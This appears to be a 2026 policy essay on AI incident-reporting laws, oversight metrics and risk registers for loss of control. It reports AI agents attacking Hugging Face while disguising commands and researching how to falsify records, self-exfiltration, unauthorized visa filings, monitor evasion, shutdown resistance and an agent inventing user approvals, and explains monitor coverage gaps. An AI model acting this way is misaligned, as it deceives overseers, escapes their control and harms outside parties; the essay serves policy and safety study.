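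All these duties fall on developers of very large models. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) objects to New York's similar approach because an agent's danger also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. It adds that developers of open-weight models often cannot observe incidents on other people's machines, and recommends collecting reports from everyone involved in deploying a model.

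### Five days for an escape, ten for a death

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
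- serious harm to property or the environment

The legal commentary *AI Act incident notification* infers from the word "any" that these outcomes are not ranked by severity. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines for these reports, counted from the day a company learns that its model was involved.

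| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company therefore has five days to report that a model copied its own weights, but ten to report that a model killed someone. The Code's definition of self-exfiltration covers a model that accesses or transfers its weights from secure storage, whether or not any damage follows. If the idle system reached its rented servers by copying itself out of its developer's data centre, the developer would apparently have to report it within five days. SB 53 would require a report of the same escape only if the system had deceived its developer.

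The deadlines are shorter for an escape that hurts nobody than for a death, which makes more sense as a ranking of urgency than of severity. Few people would consider such an escape worse than a death, but a faster report might help officials find a copied model before it spreads, while it cannot help someone who has died.

The two-day deadline applies only to irreversible disruption, which a quick response cannot undo, so urgency does not fully explain it. Officials might still use an early warning to protect other power stations or ports, but engineers often won't know within two days whether the disruption is irreversible. Under the Code, companies are to report if they reasonably suspect that their model caused the disruption, but there is no similar allowance for doubt about whether it is permanent.

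Cybersecurity breaches and self-exfiltration are not among the Act's four outcomes, so a company could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to a breach that also leads to one of those outcomes. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The Code requires data on near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident, and companies can leave the data out of the first report.

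### Applying the laws to Hugging Face

Most of California's grounds for reporting require harm that the attack on Hugging Face didn't cause. It injured nobody, as far as anyone knows, and almost certainly cost far less than $1 billion. The deception clause could still apply, because some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands and researched how to falsify records of their actions. The clause's exception for evaluations might not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff.

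It is debatable whether the agents demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, since they were mainly focused on an automated scorer. Ajeya Cotra's judgement that the incident was more than halfway to a takeover would support reporting it, but Oli Buckley's view that the models had no agenda of their own would not. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

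Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definitions. New York's "reasonably believe" wording lowers the evidence needed to show an injury, but it would not have changed this for Hugging Face, where there was no injury.

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the earlier bill, which he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

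In Europe, OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta say the EU AI Act arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it led to none of the four outcomes. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The attack might be covered because the agents took private data and published some of it, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. This argument depends on whether the data was personal, and it would not cover an intruder that only looked around.

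Official guidance has not settled the question. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. The Commission's more detailed draft guidance on serious incidents takes account of how permanent any damage to property is. But the law firm Freshfields notes that the draft concerns a separate duty for high-risk AI systems and does not address the duty on developers of general-purpose models.

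Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) report that lawyers also dispute whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. Under the Code, companies should manage risks during development, including before a model reaches the market, but because the Code is voluntary, it cannot extend the Act to events that the Act leaves out.

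The AI Office is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It then sent the companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The Office seems to have decided nothing else so far. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still said it was unclear whether OpenAI had been obliged to report the attack.

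OpenAI's other reports don't show a consistent threshold for reporting. It filed one about the German wiki that its agents took over, although nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report fell under. But OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

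### The case for requiring damage

A court can establish a death or an injury fairly easily, which matters when a company faces a fine for failing to report one. A damage requirement also keeps the number of reports small. About 2% of the coding sessions Zhang examined involved severe monitor evasion. If a company's customers ran a million sessions a day with the same rate of evasion, a duty to report every case would produce 20,000 reports a day, and officials would soon stop reading them.

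Damage also makes incidents harder to hide. An injured person can complain, and a coroner can investigate a death, but only the company may know about a harmless escape. Reporting deadlines usually start when the company discovers an incident, so a duty to report harmless escapes could discourage voluntary reviews of old test runs like the one Anthropic did. Matias and Zhang warn that the RAISE Act already gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting.

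A damage requirement still leaves uncertainty, however. Under SB 53, a prosecutor would have to show that someone was injured and that a loss of control caused the injury, but the law doesn't define loss of control. The EU's phrase "serious harm to property" is also open to wide interpretation.

### The case for reporting harmless events

The main argument for reporting harmless events is that they are the only warnings before anyone is hurt. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks so that policymakers can respond better later. A law serves that purpose poorly if it leaves out the most informative incidents of its first year. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments require reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use.

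Voluntary disclosure has been uneven. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice government form had found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. None were processed, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself told the government. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, but according to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only after a newspaper asked.

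The White House has since said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and in October it put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. But Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

The fear of too many reports is a stronger argument against a vague reporting duty than against requiring reports of harmless events. Suppose a law required a report whenever a model gained unauthorized access to an outsider's computers, copied its weights out of secure storage, or disabled a monitor outside a planned test. Anthropic's search of hundreds of millions of transcripts found only four incidents of such unauthorized access that were serious enough to disclose. Even if the law produced ten times as many reports, a small team could read them all. Investigators can also use logs to check whether these events happened, without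 predicting what the model might have done next.

The danger that companies will stop looking for incidents is harder to deal with, but American aviation has a partial solution. *AI incident reporting*, a review of reporting rules, describes how anyone in the industry can confidentially report a near miss to NASA, a neutral body that does not punish them. GovAI similarly proposes trying out safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly.

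Confidentiality would protect AI companies less, because there are so few of them that competitors could often guess who had filed an anonymous report. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face its obligations. A safe harbour also doesn't help if a company prefers not to know about incidents, so the law would have to require companies to search stored transcripts regularly and report what they find. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws don't currently specify what evidence developers must keep after an incident.

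The case for requiring companies to report harmless events seems stronger, provided that the law lists specific events and does not punish companies merely for having them. The law could penalize companies that hide an event or fail to look for one, and reserve heavier liability for events that cause damage. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to file a short confidential report about any of its models that broke into an outsider's computers, even if nobody was hurt. The visa applications might not have needed a report, because the form was open to the public.

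## Can declining oversight be measured continuously?

Laws that list reportable events can only cover a loss of control that happens on a particular day. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual form with no single defining event, in which small disruptions weaken society until something sets off a catastrophe. Passive loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another, would likewise give investigators no date to record. They would have to regularly measure how much control people still had.

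### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it.
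3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company can spend its profits on lobbying, for instance, and so win rules that increase its profits.
6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to influence outcomes or even to feed themselves.

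Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. A government funded by taxes on wages has good reason to keep its citizens productive and cooperative. It would have less reason if it were funded by taxes on AI companies' profits. No society has ever run without human labour, so nobody knows how much of the present arrangement depends on that labour.

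People might not notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one problem can make another worse. If AI took most jobs and the state shared out the proceeds, for example, citizens would keep their incomes but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The warning signs might also be faint, because people could grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrank. A company or country that held back would also risk falling behind its competitors.

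This reply shows that noticing the decline may not be enough, but it doesn't show that people would fail to act. The tobacco industry, one of Kulveit and colleagues' examples, used its money to influence policy and culture for decades, yet many governments eventually restricted smoking while voters and taxpayers still mattered to them. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and people are more likely to act in time if they can measure the decline early.

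*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before AI could replace most workers, the third step would stop partway.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it. This last measure seems weak, because laws could be incomprehensible long before AI. They leave the question of where the tipping points lie to future research.

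### Six indicators for an AI company

Measurement is easier to start at AI companies, which keep detailed records of what their agents do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. It defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if staff review as much as ever, because faster research produces more to review. Oversight capacity, such as skilled staff and monitoring tools, is a separate quantity, since a company may have reviewers and not use them.

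The table gives six indicators that a company could calculate. Some might reveal the indirect undermining of control that METR left out of its report on rogue deployments.

| Indicator | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of AI actions monitored | Actions that a monitor checks, divided by all actions by AI agents |
| Share reviewed by a person | Changes that someone other than the author reviews, divided by all changes |
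| Detection time | Median time from misbehaviour until a person learns of it |
| Override success rate | Attempts to stop or correct an agent that work within a set time, divided by all attempts |
| Share of work that AI produces without review | AI's share of the code or research, multiplied by the fraction of AI's work that nobody reviews |
| Cost of switching off | Work lost per day, after staff have moved to the best alternative |

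The highest published figure is for monitoring. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* summarises a March 2026 post in which OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside its monitoring system. But OpenAI could not confidently estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor missed. If a monitor checks 99.9% of actions and catches 60% of the misbehaviour in them, it catches about 60% overall, and extending it to the last 0.1% would barely help. OpenAI's figure also covers only coding traffic, which presumably excludes test runs like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

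The best evidence on human review comes from open-source software. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied AI projects from 224 organisations and compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Where they detected no AI use, people reviewed about 80% of changes in both periods. Where they detected AI use, the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30% between the two periods.

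Reviewers' comments per line also fell, to 46% of their early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for changes with it. But the median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code. Very roughly, with 46% as many comments per line, that means 1.3 times as many comments in total. Reviewers had far more to read, and they don't seem to have become lazier.

According to miclchen, OpenAI's monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. If an agent misbehaved one hour into a nine-hour session, detection could therefore take eight and a half hours. A median detection time also leaves out every case that nobody has detected.

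Companies publish little about how often attempts to override AI agents succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the nearest figure, reporting that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This shows how often agents needed help, not whether people could have stopped them. The rate might fall because agents had improved or because staff had stopped looking. Regular drills would be more informative. At random moments, staff could order agents to stop and record how often every copy did so within five minutes. In Palisade Research's shutdown experiments with o3, the success rate would have been about 21%.

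The share of work that AI produces without human review depends on how much of the work AI produces and how much of that people review. Companies usually publish only the first figure. The Decoder reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code going into Anthropic's production codebase. If people reviewed 70% of Claude's code, more than 24% of all the code would be AI-written and unreviewed. For research, Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do this without understanding the result.

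How disruptive it is to switch off an AI model depends on what other models are available. In the week after OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed.

Switching off every agent would disrupt much more work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so agents supplied about 76% of the working time, up from less than half before June. An agent's day and a researcher's day may not be equally valuable, however. Some OpenAI teams report that fewer researchers come to their help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them. As human alternatives to agents disappear, people may become unwilling to switch the agents off, even if the off switch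 still works.

### When 5% stays at 5%

The percentage of AI work that people review can stay the same while the amount they don't review grows greatly. Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 changes to its software each week and people review 5% of them, leaving 950 unreviewed. If output grows tenfold and people still review 5%, 9,500 changes go unreviewed each week.

| Situation | Changes a week | Reviewed | Unreviewed |
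|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 950 |
| After, with the same share reviewed | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 9,500 |
| After, with the same number reviewed | 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 9,950 |
| After, with the same number unreviewed | 10,000 | 9,050 (90.5%) | 950 |

If the number of code changes grows tenfold, reviewing 5% of them takes ten times as much reviewing, and the number of unreviewed changes still grows tenfold. To keep that number from growing, staff would have to review 181 times as many changes as before. Tenfold growth is plausible, since The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck there.

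More unreviewed work may not be more dangerous if the agents doing it have also become more reliable. If one change in 1,000 contains a serious fault, the company goes from about one unreviewed fault a week to nearly ten. If its agents also became ten times more reliable, the number would stay at about one. Chan and colleagues propose checking this by sorting finished work by how much oversight it received and comparing the defect rate in each group. The results would arrive late because some defects take months to appear.

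### Joining a trend to a line

Managers who rely on a single fixed threshold, such as "report any escape", know when to act but may miss a slow decline that never crosses it. Tracking a trend lets them see the decline, but they still have no agreed point at which to respond. Water companies do both, tracking a reservoir's level all year and deciding in advance at which level to ban hosepipes and at which to ration water.

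An AI company could set action levels in the same way. The company in the example might report to its board when unreviewed changes passed 2,000 a week, stop giving agents new permissions at 5,000, and limit the agents' output at 9,000. If output grew tenfold at a steady rate over a year, the company would reach these levels in the fourth, ninth and twelfth months. A rule that only required staff to review 5% of changes would never trigger action.

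Each action level needs a fixed starting point. If the rule is to act only when the share reviewed falls by more than 5% in a quarter, the share could fall by 3% every quarter for five years, from 80% to about 44%, without triggering the rule. The company must also choose its counting method in advance. When Bodkin and colleagues included all projects, the review rate for bulk accounts fell below 30%, but in a constant group of active projects the quarterly median was 40%. An action level of 35% would have applied only under the first method.

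The hardest part is choosing the values that should trigger action. Bodkin and colleagues find that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what values of its published metrics would trigger limits. They also cite an AI researcher who complained that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the underlying risk. That is a good objection to treating a trigger value as the point where harm begins, but a trigger can be useful without marking that point. A company could base it on a measurement of how much work its reviewers can read carefully, and tighten it if defects rise.

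Bodkin and colleagues propose a different trigger, the comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of research and orally examine the people responsible for it, who may not use AI to answer. If nobody can explain an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on it until someone can. For a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, auditors need 17 random audits if a quarter of the company's projects would fail, or 90 if only 5% would.

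Such small samples are better suited to triggering a response than to tracking a trend. If the failure rate rose from 25% to 35%, the expected number of failures in 17 audits would rise from about four to six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No AI company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's.

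Action levels would be harder to enforce across a whole society. A company's managers can withdraw an agent's permissions, but nobody has comparable authority over AI's share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

### Indicators met on paper

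A company under pressure to keep its review rate up can do so by having people click "approve". *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unless, reports Anthropic's figures for its coding tool Claude Code. Users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. If reviewers elsewhere did no better, a company where people reviewed 80% of changes would catch only about 11% of the dangerous ones.

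The records can also be false. In one of Zhang's examples, a broken tool returned empty answers to 16 questions an agent had asked its user. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. Anyone counting decisions with recorded human approval would have included about a dozen that no human had made.

Asking staff is not a reliable substitute. METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

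Companies could instead test whether their oversight works. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's systems, and recording what percentage of its harmful actions the usual safeguards catch. A company could test human reviewers similarly, by planting known faults in the changes they read. It could then multiply the share of changes reviewed by the share of faults caught, so that hasty approvals would no longer improve the result. Preferably, outsiders would do the calculation. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed independent evaluators who will monitor such metrics.

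These test results might be a reason to replace human reviewers altogether, since the automated check caught over six times as many dangerous commands. People would then review a smaller share while the company became safer, at least against the kinds of fault in the test. Bodkin and colleagues object that AI review cannot replace human understanding until it has been shown to be adequate. Staff who no longer understood the work would struggle to tell when the automated check was wrong. So a company that switches to automated review still needs to measure how well its staff understand the work, and to set an action level for that too.

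## Can loss of control and misuse share one risk register?

A government that pays for vaccines and AI monitoring out of one budget has to compare the harm from a pandemic with the harm from losing control of an AI system, though a company can set action levels for its own oversight without doing so. Governments usually make such comparisons with a risk register, a list that scores each risk for likelihood and severity. Misuse fits this kind of list more easily than loss of control does, because its harm is easier to count.

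### How the UK scores unlike risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It has 87 separate entries, from flooding to terrorism, and eight linked scenarios.

For each entry, officials write a reasonable worst case, the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a future pandemic, up to half the population falls ill, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which covers an earlier edition, the department responsible for a risk then assesses its likelihood and impact, and panels of experts challenge the results.

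| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences determine the score, so officials do not have to decide how many deaths are as bad as a month without running water. A future pandemic is rated Level 4 for likelihood and Level 5 for impact. A failure of the drinking-water supply has the same ratings, though the two would probably do very different amounts of harm.

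Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious events over two years and of all other events over five, because malicious threats change faster. An AI agent's escape from a test does not clearly belong to either group. Suppose such an escape has a 4% chance of happening in the next two years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over five years is about 9.7%. Officials would then rate the likelihood of the same escape at Level 3 if they called it malicious and at Level 4 if they called it an accident.

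### AI as a chronic risk

The British register avoids this problem by treating AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The government assesses chronic risks separately, with a different method, and departments must also show how these risks make the sudden events in the register worse. For example, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

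In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not promise this, but said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes them.

The chronic category suits passive loss of control much better than it suits an escape. The government defines an acute risk as a discrete, time-limited event that needs a sudden emergency response, and the attack on Hugging Face fits that definition well.

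But an acute entry would need a reasonable worst case, and officials would struggle to write one. Past pandemics help them decide which pandemic scenarios are too extreme to plan for. They have no past loss-of-control catastrophes to consult, and experts disagree about whether to exclude human extinction as too extreme. The impact scale also stops at Level 5, so an event that killed everyone would score the same as one the country could recover from in a few years.

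### A register with invented numbers

The next table is a small register for one large country over five years. All its numbers are invented, only to show how the method of comparison affects the ranking. The totals value each death at $10 million. The expected loss is the average total multiplied by the chance of the event.

| | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted cyberattack | Loss-of-control event |
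|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 1% | 30% | 2% |
| Average deaths if it happens | 300,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Average economic damage | $1 trillion | $198 billion | $490 billion |
| Average total | $4 trillion | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss | $40 billion | $60 billion | $10 billion |
| Reasonable worst case | $60 trillion | $1 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Chance that people permanently lose control of an essential system, such as the power grid | None | None | 0.2% |

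Each event comes first under one rule and last under another.

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected loss | Cyberattack | Pandemic | Loss of control |
| Most severe worst case | Pandemic | Loss of control | Cyberattack |
| Irreversible outcomes first, then expected loss | Loss of control | Cyberattack | Pandemic |

### Converting everything to money or deaths

A single unit gives a clear ranking, but the ranking depends on how the analyst converts deaths into dollars. If the analyst valued a death at more than about $16.8 million, the pandemic would rank above the cyberattack. If the analyst counted only deaths, the pandemic would rank far ahead, with 3,000 expected deaths compared with 60 for the cyberattack and 20 for loss of control.

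The bigger problem for loss of control is that the total gives no value to control itself. It counts only the damage an AI system does, as do the dollar figures that Stix and colleagues used for their three degrees. A panel could add a price for control, perhaps based on the option value of a working off switch. The average loss-of-control event would need to cost another $2.5 trillion to match the cyberattack. Loss of control would rank first if the panel chose $3 trillion and last if it chose $1 trillion, and the panel would have no market price or past case to support either figure.

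The probability is just as uncertain. Loss of control would also match misuse if its probability were 12% instead of 2%, and a reasonable forecaster could be wrong by that much.

### Keeping the dimensions separate

An analyst could instead list deaths, economic damage and lost control separately. This preserves information ministers need, since vaccines help with one kind of harm and backup generators with another. But it often produces no ranking. In the invented register, the loss-of-control event is much less likely than the cyberattack but worse in every other respect, so someone still has to decide how much the difference in likelihood matters.

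The British rule of scoring an event by its most severe consequences produces a ranking, and the government could add control as an eighth dimension. The ranking would then depend on how officials defined the top level, Level 5. If Level 5 meant only that nobody could switch the system off, the idle system on its rented servers would have the same impact score as a pandemic. A better definition would depend on what the system controlled, such as hospitals or the food supply.

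Plotting the scores on a matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved in 2008. He found that a typical matrix can reliably compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), matrices do worst when likelihood falls as impact rises, and can then be worse than choosing at random.

A two-by-two matrix shows how this can happen. Suppose likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, and a risk is Low if both are below 0.5 and Medium if only one is above 0.5. Suppose also that the two numbers always add up to 0.75, so worse events are less likely. A risk with likelihood 0.4 and impact 0.35 is Low, and its expected loss (likelihood times impact) is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.05 and impact 0.7 is Medium, but its expected loss is only 0.035. Under these assumptions, every Medium risk has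 a smaller expected loss than every Low one.

AI risks probably follow a similar pattern, since agents exceed their instructions every day but have never caused a catastrophe. However, the example is deliberately extreme, and the British likelihood scale is better designed. Each boundary between its levels is five times the one below. If the impact levels rose by the same factor, officials could add each event's likelihood and impact levels, and an event whose total was at least two higher than another's would always have the larger expected loss.

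That guarantee fails for Level 5, the highest impact level, because it has no upper limit. A $1 trillion cyberattack and a $60 trillion pandemic could both be Level 5. People most want to compare the worst AI scenarios, but these all belong in Level 5, where a matrix is least informative.

### Putting irreversible outcomes first

The third rule ranks any event that might permanently deprive people of something essential above every event that cannot. This puts loss of control first in the invented register without anyone having to put a value on control. But loss of control would still rank first if the chance of a permanent loss were one in a billion, and ministers would have to prepare for it before a cyberattack with a 30% chance of happening.

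Ignoring events below a minimum probability would prevent this, but a small change in an estimate could then move an event from first to last. Suppose the minimum is 0.1%. At 0.2%, the loss-of-control event ranks first. If a new study lowered the estimate to 0.09%, it would rank last, although nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

The ranking also depends on which permanent losses count. Deaths are permanent too, and the average pandemic in the register kills 300 times as many people as the average loss-of-control event. If the rule covered any event that could kill 100,000 people, the pandemic would also qualify, and its larger expected loss would put it first. Anyone who wants to rank loss of control first therefore has to argue that permanently losing control of a power grid is worse than a very large number of deaths, not just that it is irreversible.

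The rule is more useful for flagging events than for ranking them. A register could rank events another way and flag those with a credible chance of permanent loss, so that ministers know which ones they may be unable to correct later.

### One catastrophe line for every risk

Analysts could also choose a level of harm that everyone would call a catastrophe and estimate each risk's chance of exceeding it. This is close to what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a risk threshold. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. For instance, a regulator might allow at most a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues draw on other industries and find that AI companies do not seem to use such limits.

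Their main argument for risk thresholds is that they are more principled, because they concern the harm people want to avoid, and their main argument against them is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mostly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A shared risk threshold in a register may therefore help people think about different kinds of risk before it can help rank them.

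The position of the line matters a great deal, as two more rows of invented numbers show.

| Chance of a loss above | AI-assisted pandemic | AI-assisted cyberattack | Loss-of-control event |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.9% | 15% | 1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The cyberattack ranks first under the lower threshold and last under the higher one. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which falls somewhere between the two. A threshold that can be met by either deaths or dollars implies an exchange rate between them, here very roughly $100 million per death.

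Even so, this method can include a harm that has no price, which the others cannot. The regulator could define a catastrophe as a loss above $1 trillion or the permanent loss of control over an essential system. In the invented register, the loss-of-control event would then have a 0.2% to 0.4% chance of being a catastrophe, depending on how often the two outcomes occur together. People would have to agree that both outcomes are catastrophes, but not on which is worse.

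### When an AI system causes the pandemic

An AI system that escapes control could do damage by many of the same methods as a human attacker, so the three entries may be less separate than they look. Of the 12 scenarios whose costs Stix and colleagues could estimate, two ended in engineered pandemics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an entry in which an attacker's malware makes a water company lose control of its systems, people die, and recovery could take several months. An AI agent that nobody had told to attack could do the same.

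Suppose the loss-of-control event's expected loss of $10 billion consists of $4 billion from pathogens, $3 billion from cyberattacks and $3 billion from everything else. If the other two entries cover every pandemic and cyberattack that involves AI, they already include $7 billion of that loss. Adding the three entries gives $110 billion, which counts the $7 billion twice, so the correct total is $103 billion.

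It is better to record the cause and the kind of damage separately than to correct the total by cutting the loss-of-control entry to $3 billion. Preventing loss of control would still save $10 billion, so the smaller entry would understate its importance.

| Cause | Through a pathogen | Through a cyberattack | In other ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person misuses AI | $36 billion | $57 billion | Not covered | $93 billion |
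| People lose control of an AI system | $4 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | $60 billion | $3 billion | $103 billion |

Each row shows how much harm people could avoid by preventing one cause, and each column shows how much harm of one kind they should prepare for. Analysts can add up the row totals or the column totals, but not both.

Some events involve both misuse and loss of control. A thief might steal a model to attack a bank, then lose control of it, and the model might attack a hospital instead. The register needs a rule for these events, such as entering the whole event under whichever cause came first and noting the other. That rule would put the hospital attack under misuse and slightly understate the harm from loss of control, but it would count the damage only once.

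The British government already does some of its emergency planning around consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services. A hospital needs a generator in a blackout whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent caused it. But this planning offers little guidance on how to stop an AI system that is still running and may react to what responders do.

Overlap also makes it harder to spend money well, even if every entry is correct. *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list can be the wrong way to choose safeguards if their benefits are uncertain and correlated. Suppose a company can afford two of three safeguards, any of which would stop an escaped agent if it worked. Two of them each have a 60% chance of working, but both rely on reading the agent's written reasoning, so they succeed or fail together. The third has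 an independent 50% chance. A company working down a priority list would choose the first two, which together have a 60% chance of stopping the agent. Replacing one of them with the third would raise the chance to 80%.

### Anthropic's three "low" ratings

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a rare public attempt to rate loss of control and misuse side by side. The table shows three of its ratings for the risk of catastrophic harm.

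| Threat | Rating | What changed after the February report |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Anthropic raised the rating from very low |
| Automated research | Low | Anthropic became less confident, as its best tests had saturated |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Low | Anthropic corrected February's very low to low |

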